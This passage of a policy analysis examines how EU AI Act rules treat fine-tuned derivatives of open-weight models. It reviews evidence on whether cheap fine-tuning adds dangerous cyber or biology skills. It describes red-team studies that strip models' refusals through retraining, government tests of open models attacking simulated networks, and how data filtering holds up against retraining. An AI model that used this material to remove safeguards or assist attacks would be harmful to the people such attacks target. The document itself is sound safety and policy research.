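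But their formula measures error on general text, and by that measure Cisco's run would have improved the model by about 0.005%, far too little to detect, because the gain was in one field. In a footnote they allow for exceptions, citing a 2023 paper from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, about a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's results with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Their paper makes a good case that compute thresholds miss some modifications they should cover, but it proposes other compute thresholds as the remedy, and a trigger based on dangerous skill goes further than that.

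### A derivative whose risks nobody has to assess

Portcullis, the hypothetical firm in Ghent, shows how the gap opens. Suppose that training on security material makes its model better at exploiting software flaws as well as finding them, and that Portcullis publishes the weights. Every party can then follow the rules without anyone assessing the danger:

1. The original model is far below the threshold for systemic-risk models, so its developer owes only paperwork. The developer need not test whether the model can help an attacker, or consider what other people might train it to do.
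2. Portcullis used a thousandth of the original compute, so under the Commission's FAQ it has no duties for the model.
3. A company that builds the derivative into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, but the heavy duties apply only if the product has a high-risk use.
4. A criminal who downloads the weights breaks the law by using them, at which point the assessment would come too late.

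Lowering the one-third threshold would not close this gap. Even at 0.01%, Portcullis would be the provider of an ordinary model, so it would have to document its security data but not test what the model had learned from them. A trigger based on dangerous skill would have to both make the modifier responsible and impose safety duties.

Cisco's small reasoning model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one security test, which suggests that models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP are not necessarily weak in dangerous skills.

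### What the developer of a systemic-risk model owes

Someone must assess the risk of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the fullest answer to how far that duty extends to versions modified by unrelated parties. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

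Most of a signatory's duties apply before release. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. The robustness required depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that publishes weights can therefore hardly rely on the model's refusals if a short training run removes them. The developer must also leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment and for people who disable its safeguards. Possible measures include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first. If the developer concludes that the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must not release the model.

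Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release. The Code's examples include monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums, and collecting reports of terms-of-use violations. A serious incident involving the model "or a similar model" is a reason to revise the risk assessment, and a derivative is very similar to the original. Another reason is a change in the model's capabilities through further post-training. It is less clear whether this covers post-training by a third party, because the guidelines treat only the developer's own later work as part of the same model.

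The Code is strictest about incidents. A signatory that learns its model led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm must tell the AI Office within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. "Indirectly" could cover harm done with a derivative of the model. Signatories must also tell modifiers how to report incidents, but the Code does not bind modifiers, so they may choose not to report.

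A developer that signs the European Commission's Code doesn't have to test other people's derivatives of its model or keep a list of them. The Code recognises the importance of cooperating with modifiers, but only in a recital. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer may have to withdraw or recall the model, which stops new downloads from its own page but leaves existing copies in use. Its duty to protect the weights against theft ends once it publishes them.

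The developer's responsibility for strangers' derivatives is thus largely a duty of foresight. The European Commission's criterion implies that an original developer can foresee the effect of modifications that use less than one-third of the original model's training compute. Experts who advised the Commission doubt this. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) reported knowing of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they were sceptical that one would appear soon. Their comment applies to small runs as well as large ones, since what a model learns depends on data that the developer has not seen.

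However, adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, according to the same paper. This helps the developer, who can test some modifications itself and need not worry that every small fine-tuning run will produce an expert model.

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek make some of the open models that people most often adapt, but as of September 2026 they were not on the European Commission's list of companies that had signed the Code. The list included Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Act's duties still apply to non-signatories, which have to show by other means how they comply. According to the guidelines, they should expect more requests for information, including about modifications made throughout a model's life.

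### Whether the legal test could catch a dangerous derivative

Defenders of the present rules can reply that compute is only an indication of significant change. Under the guidelines' wording, though not the FAQ's, someone who gives a model a dangerous new skill could become a provider even if the modification used little compute.

The argument's effect depends on the original model. If that was a systemic-risk model, the modifier would take on the safety duties, and the test could do what critics want without a change in the law. If the original was an ordinary model, as in the Portcullis case, the modifier would have to do only paperwork.

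The rules cover only general-purpose models, so a very narrow derivative might escape them altogether. If a modifier let a model's other abilities decay, as happened in part with the drug-only version of TxGemma, the modifier could fall outside the rules even though the model kept its dangerous skill.

The test also needs a way to measure "significant" change, and the method that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer would overlook a narrow skill. They would measure a model's level in four broad cognitive domains before and after the modification and add up the differences. Suppose one derivative improves by 2 points in a single domain and another by 0.6 points in each of the four. The totals are 2.0 and 2.4, so with a threshold of 2.2, only the second would count as a new model. They considered using the largest single difference instead, which would reverse the ranking, but preferred the sum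 because successive changes in the same direction add up consistently. They acknowledge that their method would not treat a model as new if it had only improved at a few specific tasks.

They also describe a narrower method that compares two models' answers question by question, which regulators could apply to chosen fields. They rejected it as the main test because the Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They note that fine-tuning a model to be highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge could affect whether it counts as a systemic-risk model, but set that question aside. According to a European Commission notice (2025), the collection of studies that includes their report informed the guidelines.

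### Designation by the Commission

The other reply is that, since August 2025, the European Commission has been able to classify a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In its FAQ, the Commission describes this power as a provision for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. The safety duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Unlike the capability-change test, designation could bring safety duties for a derivative of an ordinary model.

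The difficulty is that the Commission must find the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors it should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, benchmark results, and the number of business and private users. Most of these factors concern size, breadth or reach. A derivative with 8 billion parameters and a few hundred downloads would score low on nearly all of them, even if it were very good at one harmful task.

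The Act's wording does not rule out comparing models field by field. On that reading, a derivative that equalled the best models at cyberattack would match their capabilities in the field that matters. But the European Commission treats having such capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", which fits a judgement of the whole model better.

The standard also rises over time, since the Commission says it is not fixed and expects it to change as capabilities increase. A derivative that could help with a serious attack in 2026 may be far below the level that counts as advanced in 2028, although the attack would do as much damage then. Supporters of a moving standard can answer that defences will have improved by that time. This argument is more convincing for software flaws, which defenders can patch, than for pathogens.

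The Commission also designates models one at a time, after someone has noticed them, and modifiers below the one-third line need not tell anyone what they have made. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, so the Commission would have to conclude that a modifier was a provider before it could place them on the modifier. If it designated the original model instead, the duties would fall on a developer who may have had no part in the dangerous training.

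The Commission could start by adding benchmarks and indicators to the systemic-risk rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the AI Act already allows. These might include a test of dangerous skills, which would help decide which models pose systemic risk, but not who counts as the provider of a derivative.

On balance, the capability-change test is a remedy for derivatives of systemic-risk models if the Commission is willing to depart from its FAQ. Safety duties can apply to a narrow derivative of a smaller model only through designation, which is difficult unless the Commission compares models field by field.

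### Who asks for a different trigger

Criticism of compute thresholds is much more common than support for a trigger based on dangerous skill. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argued in 2024 that the AI Act's threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it without making their models less dangerous. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 that year, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Neither was writing specifically about modifiers.

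Among those who addressed modifiers, BSA came closest to a risk-based trigger, though it wanted fewer duties. Williams and colleagues would consider such a trigger only where the original model is already regulated. Hacker and Holweg look at the kind of modification instead.

Concern about biological weapons produced the clearest precedent for considering what a model has learned. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Both thresholds measured compute, but the type of training data determined which one applied. The lower threshold would not have covered a general language model fine-tuned on a small amount of biology text, because most of its training data would have been ordinary language.

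In 2026, policy proposals have moved closer to a skill-based trigger, but none has adopted one. In its June report, CERRE urged operators to anticipate which modifications will bring new obligations, and warned that general-purpose and agentic systems are especially hard to classify by risk. The report covered AI systems and did not propose new duties for models that gain new skills. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold. If the Commission raises it, more open models will fall outside the systemic-risk class, and their developers will no longer have to consider what fine-tuning by others might add.

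## How much dangerous skill fine-tuning adds

A trigger based on dangerous skill is useful only if modifiers can give models such skills with little computing. Defenders of the one-third criterion assume this rarely happens, while its critics assume it can. There is little public evidence. OpenAI has published one deliberate attempt to make an open model dangerous, government institutes have measured what open models can do as released, and one laboratory trial has tested whether AI help lets beginners do real biology.

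### Three ways to a higher score

Further training can raise a model's score on a test of dangerous skill by removing refusals, without adding any skill. Developers train their assistants to decline harmful requests, so a released model may score zero on questions it could answer. Once further training removes the refusals, anyone with a copy can use the skill the model already had.

Training can also recover knowledge that a model has but seldom produces, perhaps because the test asks for it in an unfamiliar form. Better instructions or repeated attempts may bring out the same knowledge without training. Training can also add skill that the model lacked, by teaching it new facts or giving it practice at a task it could not do before.

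Suppose a model refuses all 100 questions on a test and scores 0. With its refusals removed, it answers 40 correctly. Better instructions and a search tool raise the score to 50, and training on new material raises it to 60. Comparing the first score with the last gives a gain of 60 points, but the new material accounts for only 10 of them.

Whether fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has or adds new ones matters for deciding who should be responsible. The original developer can test what its model would do without refusals and look for hidden knowledge, because both are already in the weights, but it can't test for skills that someone else's data will add later. Stronger evidence that fine-tuning adds skill therefore strengthens the case for placing duties on the modifier.

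### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which is little guide to how dangerous a model could become once strangers retrain it.

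OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that training the original model took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At an assumed $2 per chip hour, and with the chip speed and 5–20% utilisation used earlier, $1 million buys 2–7% of that and $10 million buys 18–73%. The attacker would have to spend at least about $5 million to cross the one-third line. On this estimate the original model is also below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk, and the Act's safety duties would not by default require a test like OpenAI's.

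Wallace and colleagues trained one version to stop refusing, then trained further versions on problems from each field with the reinforcement learning methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They compared these versions with the original model and, in biology, with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used o3, a hosted OpenAI model, as a stand-in for what an attacker could already get elsewhere. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in its safety framework. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not the most demanding comparison available.

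Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test.

In biology the scores rose substantially. The original model scored zero on long written questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The retrained version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. Wallace and colleagues had also trained it specifically to find errors in laboratory procedures, but it did not reach expert level at that task. It scored one point above o3 on one of their four main tests and below o3 on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the retrained versions averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

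Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it use a browser. They had trained the model to search the web more effectively, but the information it found was already public. Little of the gain therefore counts as new biological skill in the model's weights. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not improve the scores, so better questioning did not uncover much hidden knowledge either.

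OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, and an attacker could try putting the missing text back. After the team removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that had trained on the full amount. Wallace and colleagues concluded that attackers might find no quick gains in extra biology text. They did not test this, and they list adding such text among the methods that could have raised the scores further.

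Fine-tuning added almost no skill at cyberattacks. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from public hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level ones that it had not seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

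Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools, made little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability that open models already offered, and their results contributed to the decision to release it.

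OpenAI had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer because it wanted to publish the model it was testing. The team made some effort to guard against this by using its best training methods and having an outside organisation run part of the tests. But its training sets were small, its hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were simple. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on what a model could do. Another limitation makes gpt-oss seem to add more dangerous skill than it does. Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to retrain the rival open models, so those models look weaker than an attacker could make them.

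### What later models suggest about cyber skill

Published tests of newer open models have mostly left out fine-tuning, so OpenAI's study has no obvious successor for the models of 2026. The closest substitute comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 about two months later. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both have the same base model, so every improvement comes from post-training. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation, which means using a software flaw to attack a system.

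This result seems to contradict OpenAI's, since post-training on an unchanged base added a great deal of cyber skill to Z.ai's model and almost none to OpenAI's. The kind of training may explain the difference. OpenAI gave its model extra practice at hacking, but the model was failing because it could not keep a long task on course. Z.ai reports large gains in complex coding and long tasks, and writes that cyber ability grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. A model that gets better at long tasks in general will probably also get better at attacking computers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives another explanation, that Chinese laboratories are deliberately fine-tuning open models to be better at cyber tasks. Both explanations could be true of GLM-5.3.

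If general ability is the bottleneck, the evidence partly supports a compute criterion. A small training run on security material would add little to a model that its developer had already trained heavily, but a large run on general software work would add a lot. Cursor's Composer 2, which very probably crossed the one-third line, had the second kind of training. Its ability to exploit flaws may well have risen with its programming ability, but Cursor's published scores measure only programming, so they don't settle the matter. Z.ai's claim does not show that a large amount of compute is necessary, because we can't tell from an unchanged base how long the later training ran.

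Cisco's first security model shows that cheap training can still raise some scores. But its base was a small model from 2024, and its nine-point gain was on a test of knowledge of a published classification scheme, not the ability to attack. Some of the gain may have come from the extra text making knowledge already in Llama easier to recall. The advantage was also short-lived, since a newer general model of the same size beat Cisco's later specialist on half of the security tests.

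These results suggest that fine-tuning adds most where the original developer has trained least, since an old 8-billion-parameter model has more room for improvement than a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this directly for dangerous skills, and the results being compared come from different models, tests and training methods.

### How close open models are to the best closed ones

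A modifier starts with whatever the best open models can already do. Since January 2026, these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The gap was eight points, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

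The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models in cyberattack alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that call for ten years of experience. It also used simulated networks, on which a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. The attack on one network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI added its own cyber index, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

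| Source | Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 months |
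| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months applies only to the best open model. On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the strongest even then. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure suggests that the narrowing may have stopped. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

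UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required it to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest closed models reached step 28.5.

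The models look much closer in Z.ai's own numbers. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One test from the developer is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's index. The comparison may also be flawed, because the public versions of closed American models have safeguards that can make them refuse such work. Z.ai probably could not have those safeguards switched off, as the government institutes did for their tests.

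Other analysts doubt that any single figure for the lag is right. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can be worse than the original. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that standard tests use simple set-ups, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code.

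Even if open models lagged by a year, modifiers would start with a far stronger model than Wallace and colleagues had. On Epoch AI's index, their starting model, gpt-oss-120b, scores 140.8, and o3, which they used as a benchmark for danger, scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, but an open model now probably equals o3 in general ability even unmodified. If biology followed the same four-month lag, open models would have matched ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High, by about the end of 2025. That estimate extrapolates from general ability, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

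Someone who wants a model that is good at hacking may therefore gain more by waiting for a newer open model than by fine-tuning a current one. OpenAI's specialised training improved gpt-oss's hacking by no more than the margin of error. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, and Kimi K3, released about a month later, reached step 17. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker can afford many attempts with the weaker models.

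A modifier can also wait for each new open model and apply the same cheap training to it, and a small gain could matter once the starting point is close to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High without any single large step, and that even small open models might get there if progress continued.

Removing refusals already makes almost no difference for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 attempted every task the two institutes gave it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few but complied when AISI asked again. Refusals matter more in biology, where the original gpt-oss would not answer at all.

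### From test scores to real ability

All these scores measure performance on tests. AISI states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. On open-ended questions, they exceed the institute's expert baseline by up to 60%. If these scores translated directly into practical ability, a beginner with a chatbot should do far better in a laboratory than one without.

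*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, and worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

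Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It was more successful at growing cells (68.8% against the internet group's 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by about a third, with a plausible range from a 31% reduction to a 135% increase. Applied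 to the internet group's 6.6%, the central estimate gives 8.7% and the upper end 15.5%.

The participants' accounts help explain the gap between test scores and results. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Members of the AI group found their models less useful at the end than near the beginning. The models explained routine procedures well, but they often gave wrong answers when they had to work with genetic sequences or choose materials.

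Hong and colleagues tested general models from mid-2025, not biology specialists, so the trial can't show what a fine-tuned model would add. A specialist model might make fewer of those mistakes, but it could not give people the manual skill they lacked. AI models have also improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice using them. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstated the help beginners got in 2025, but weaker evidence about beginners with a 2026 model. It provides no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might benefit more from accurate advice.

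Scores on cyberattack tests should carry over better to real attacks, because both take place on a computer. Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones", a simulated network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if given initial access. However, the simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included.

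Epoch AI's October report on browser security is closer to real conditions. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the flaws were no longer secret. But the attacks worked on real software, at low cost, using a general model that no outside party had to fine-tune.

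### Documented misuse

If fine-tuned open models were causing serious harm, one might expect security agencies and researchers to have found cases. The public record contains few, and none clearly shows what fine-tuning contributed. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This is the most serious reported case, but nothing in the report shows that the attackers had fine-tuned the model behind the agents, and they may have used a published model unchanged.

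Modified models are in circulation. Wallace and colleagues list several "uncensored" versions of open models, and cite a 2023 paper on FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots for criminals, as evidence that attackers may retrain models for harm. That paper deals with social engineering, meaning attacks that deceive people instead of breaking software. Such attacks require persuasive writing, which most general models can already produce. Williams and colleagues point to a growing body of technical work on how modifiers can increase risk, but showing that something is possible does not show that anyone has done it to cause harm.

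The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because misuse of open models is harder to detect than misuse of hosted ones. OpenAI can see how customers use its hosted models, and has published reports on state-backed groups and others who misused them. Nobody can monitor a derivative that runs on a criminal's own computers, and AISI makes the same point about open models in general. Investigators who find that an attack used AI may recover the text or code it produced without learning which model wrote it or how that model was trained.

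### The missing experiment

The evidence on refusals is strong enough to act on. OpenAI removed them with almost no loss of the model's other abilities, other people have done the same to many models, and the latest open models hardly refuse cyber tasks at all. Regulators can assume that a published model will soon be available without refusals. The evidence on hidden knowledge comes mainly from gpt-oss, where better questioning uncovered little, and that result may not hold for models with less post-training. The evidence on added skill consists of one careful negative result in cyberattack, one large gain that Z.ai measured itself after training of unknown size, and a biology result in which added skill played at most a minor part.

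An experiment that could settle the dispute would start with a strong open model from 2026 and remove its refusals. Testers would first get the best results they could with instructions and tools alone, to account for hidden knowledge. They would then fine-tune copies with different amounts of compute, for instance 0.03%, 1%, 10% and 33% of the original, and test them all on tasks that nobody had trained on. The results would show whether dangerous skill rises steadily with compute, appears at a small fraction of it, or barely changes below the Commission's line. Repeating the tests on the next general release would show how long any advantage lasts. AISI and CAISI have the tests and the necessary security, and could publish the scores without releasing the models, data or training methods.

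Scores alone would not show how much a biology specialist helps people. Measuring that would take a much larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues, with a third group using the specialist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, by the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The researchers would also have to build a dangerous specialist and give it to volunteers, which is a good reason to run the cheaper computer tests first.

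## Whether the original developer can prevent dangerous derivatives

Even if cheap fine-tuning can add dangerous skills, exempting modifiers could still be safe if the original developer can build in protections that survive fine-tuning by others. Developers have tried training models to refuse dangerous requests, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and training models to resist later changes. They can also choose whether and how to release the weights.

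### Why refusals do not last

Refusal training comes after pretraining, uses far less data, and mostly teaches the model when to withhold what it knows, without removing that knowledge. Further training changes the weights again, and ordinary new data doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals. A hospital's discharge letters, for instance, contain no dangerous requests for the model to decline.

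As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a small amount of further training has consistently undone safety training of this kind. Modifiers can also undo it by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards hold up, cites several studies in which harmless fine-tuning weakened them, and notes that developers often test safety only on the original model. A well-meaning firm can therefore unknowingly publish a derivative that is less safe than the model it downloaded.

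Others remove refusals on purpose. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that this offers limited protection, because a skilled team needs to remove the safeguards only once and then anyone can download the result. Their report, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

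Alongside the weights, some developers publish a filter that screens questions and answers for harmful content. Whoever runs the model can switch the filter off, but Tse and colleagues still think filters are worthwhile because they prevent accidental misuse and give product makers something to build on.

They also cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models get larger. Removing safeguards would therefore reveal more abilities in the most capable open models than in small ones.

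### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also makes it hard to retrain the model to acquire that knowledge. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team filtered out text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The strictest filter deleted every document flagged by a keyword check, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stretch of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

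The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, designed as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version that hid the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

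O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The protection largely held through 10,000 training steps (each an update of the weights on a small batch of examples) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled the other safeguards. This second result is more relevant to the hospital with its discharge letters.

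Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models originally trained on, far below the Commission's one-third threshold. A modifier would need some 183 billion tokens, about 600 times as many, to reach it. Cisco trained its security model on almost 17 times as many tokens as the experiment used. The experiment shows that filtering can slow down someone with little data. It does not show whether filtering protects against a modification using even 1% of the original compute, which would still leave the modifier without any duties.

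O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the scarcity of good data. The test and its text collections cost their makers over $200,000, and the researchers suspect that genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of such material a modifier would need.

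Filtering also fails when the missing information comes from outside the model. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, as a search tool would. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a forbidden subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could read the passages without the model. This argument is fair for simple facts, but less so for a long project in which the model has to put many passages together.

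There are other reasons for caution. The models were weak for their size, and the team tested only multiple-choice knowledge. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that this is a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give. Stronger attacks than the researchers could devise may also exist, so the true limit may be lower.

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), disputes the main result. It argues that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject won't necessarily be slow to learn it. Two models that give identical answers can respond quite differently to the same training step, and a model that has read nothing on a subject may still have related knowledge to build on. The paper reports that rearranging the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, with little computation, gave it the same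 apparent resistance as the filtered one. The filtered model's resistance therefore doesn't show that filtering provided the protection. On this account, filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining. The objection concerns how fast a model relearns, so it doesn't challenge the finding that filtered models knew less at the end of their original training.

### Where filtering is likely to work

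Casper and colleagues find that, although results are mixed, removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to protect a model better than removing a niche topic. Filtering does little against tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without precise knowledge. OpenAI's partial filter on gpt-oss achieved little, which shows that results depend heavily on the details of the filtering. Most developers don't report how much they filtered, so comparisons are difficult.

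The same approach has faced a harder test in DNA models. A genome language model trains on genetic sequences instead of text and predicts how a sequence continues. It can't converse, write code or do the other varied tasks that would make it a general-purpose model under the AI Act, so the one-third criterion and the duties attached to it would not apply. The usual precaution is to leave viral sequences out of the training data. For example, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

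*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) examines whether excluding data from training still limits a model's abilities after deliberate fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites it as one of two demonstrations that modifiers can restore the missing ability when the excluded data are public. GovAI concludes that exclusion slows or deters misuse but does not block it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that models could in some cases rapidly recover excluded knowledge, for example by generalising between related species, and that some of it may be present without any retraining.

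These results don't carry over directly to language models. Genetic sequences of many viruses are available in public databases, but a good collection of texts on weapons is not, and a virus resembles its relatives more closely than one biology article resembles another. The results do fit the pattern that Casper and colleagues describe, in which a narrow gap in the data is easier to fill than a wide one.

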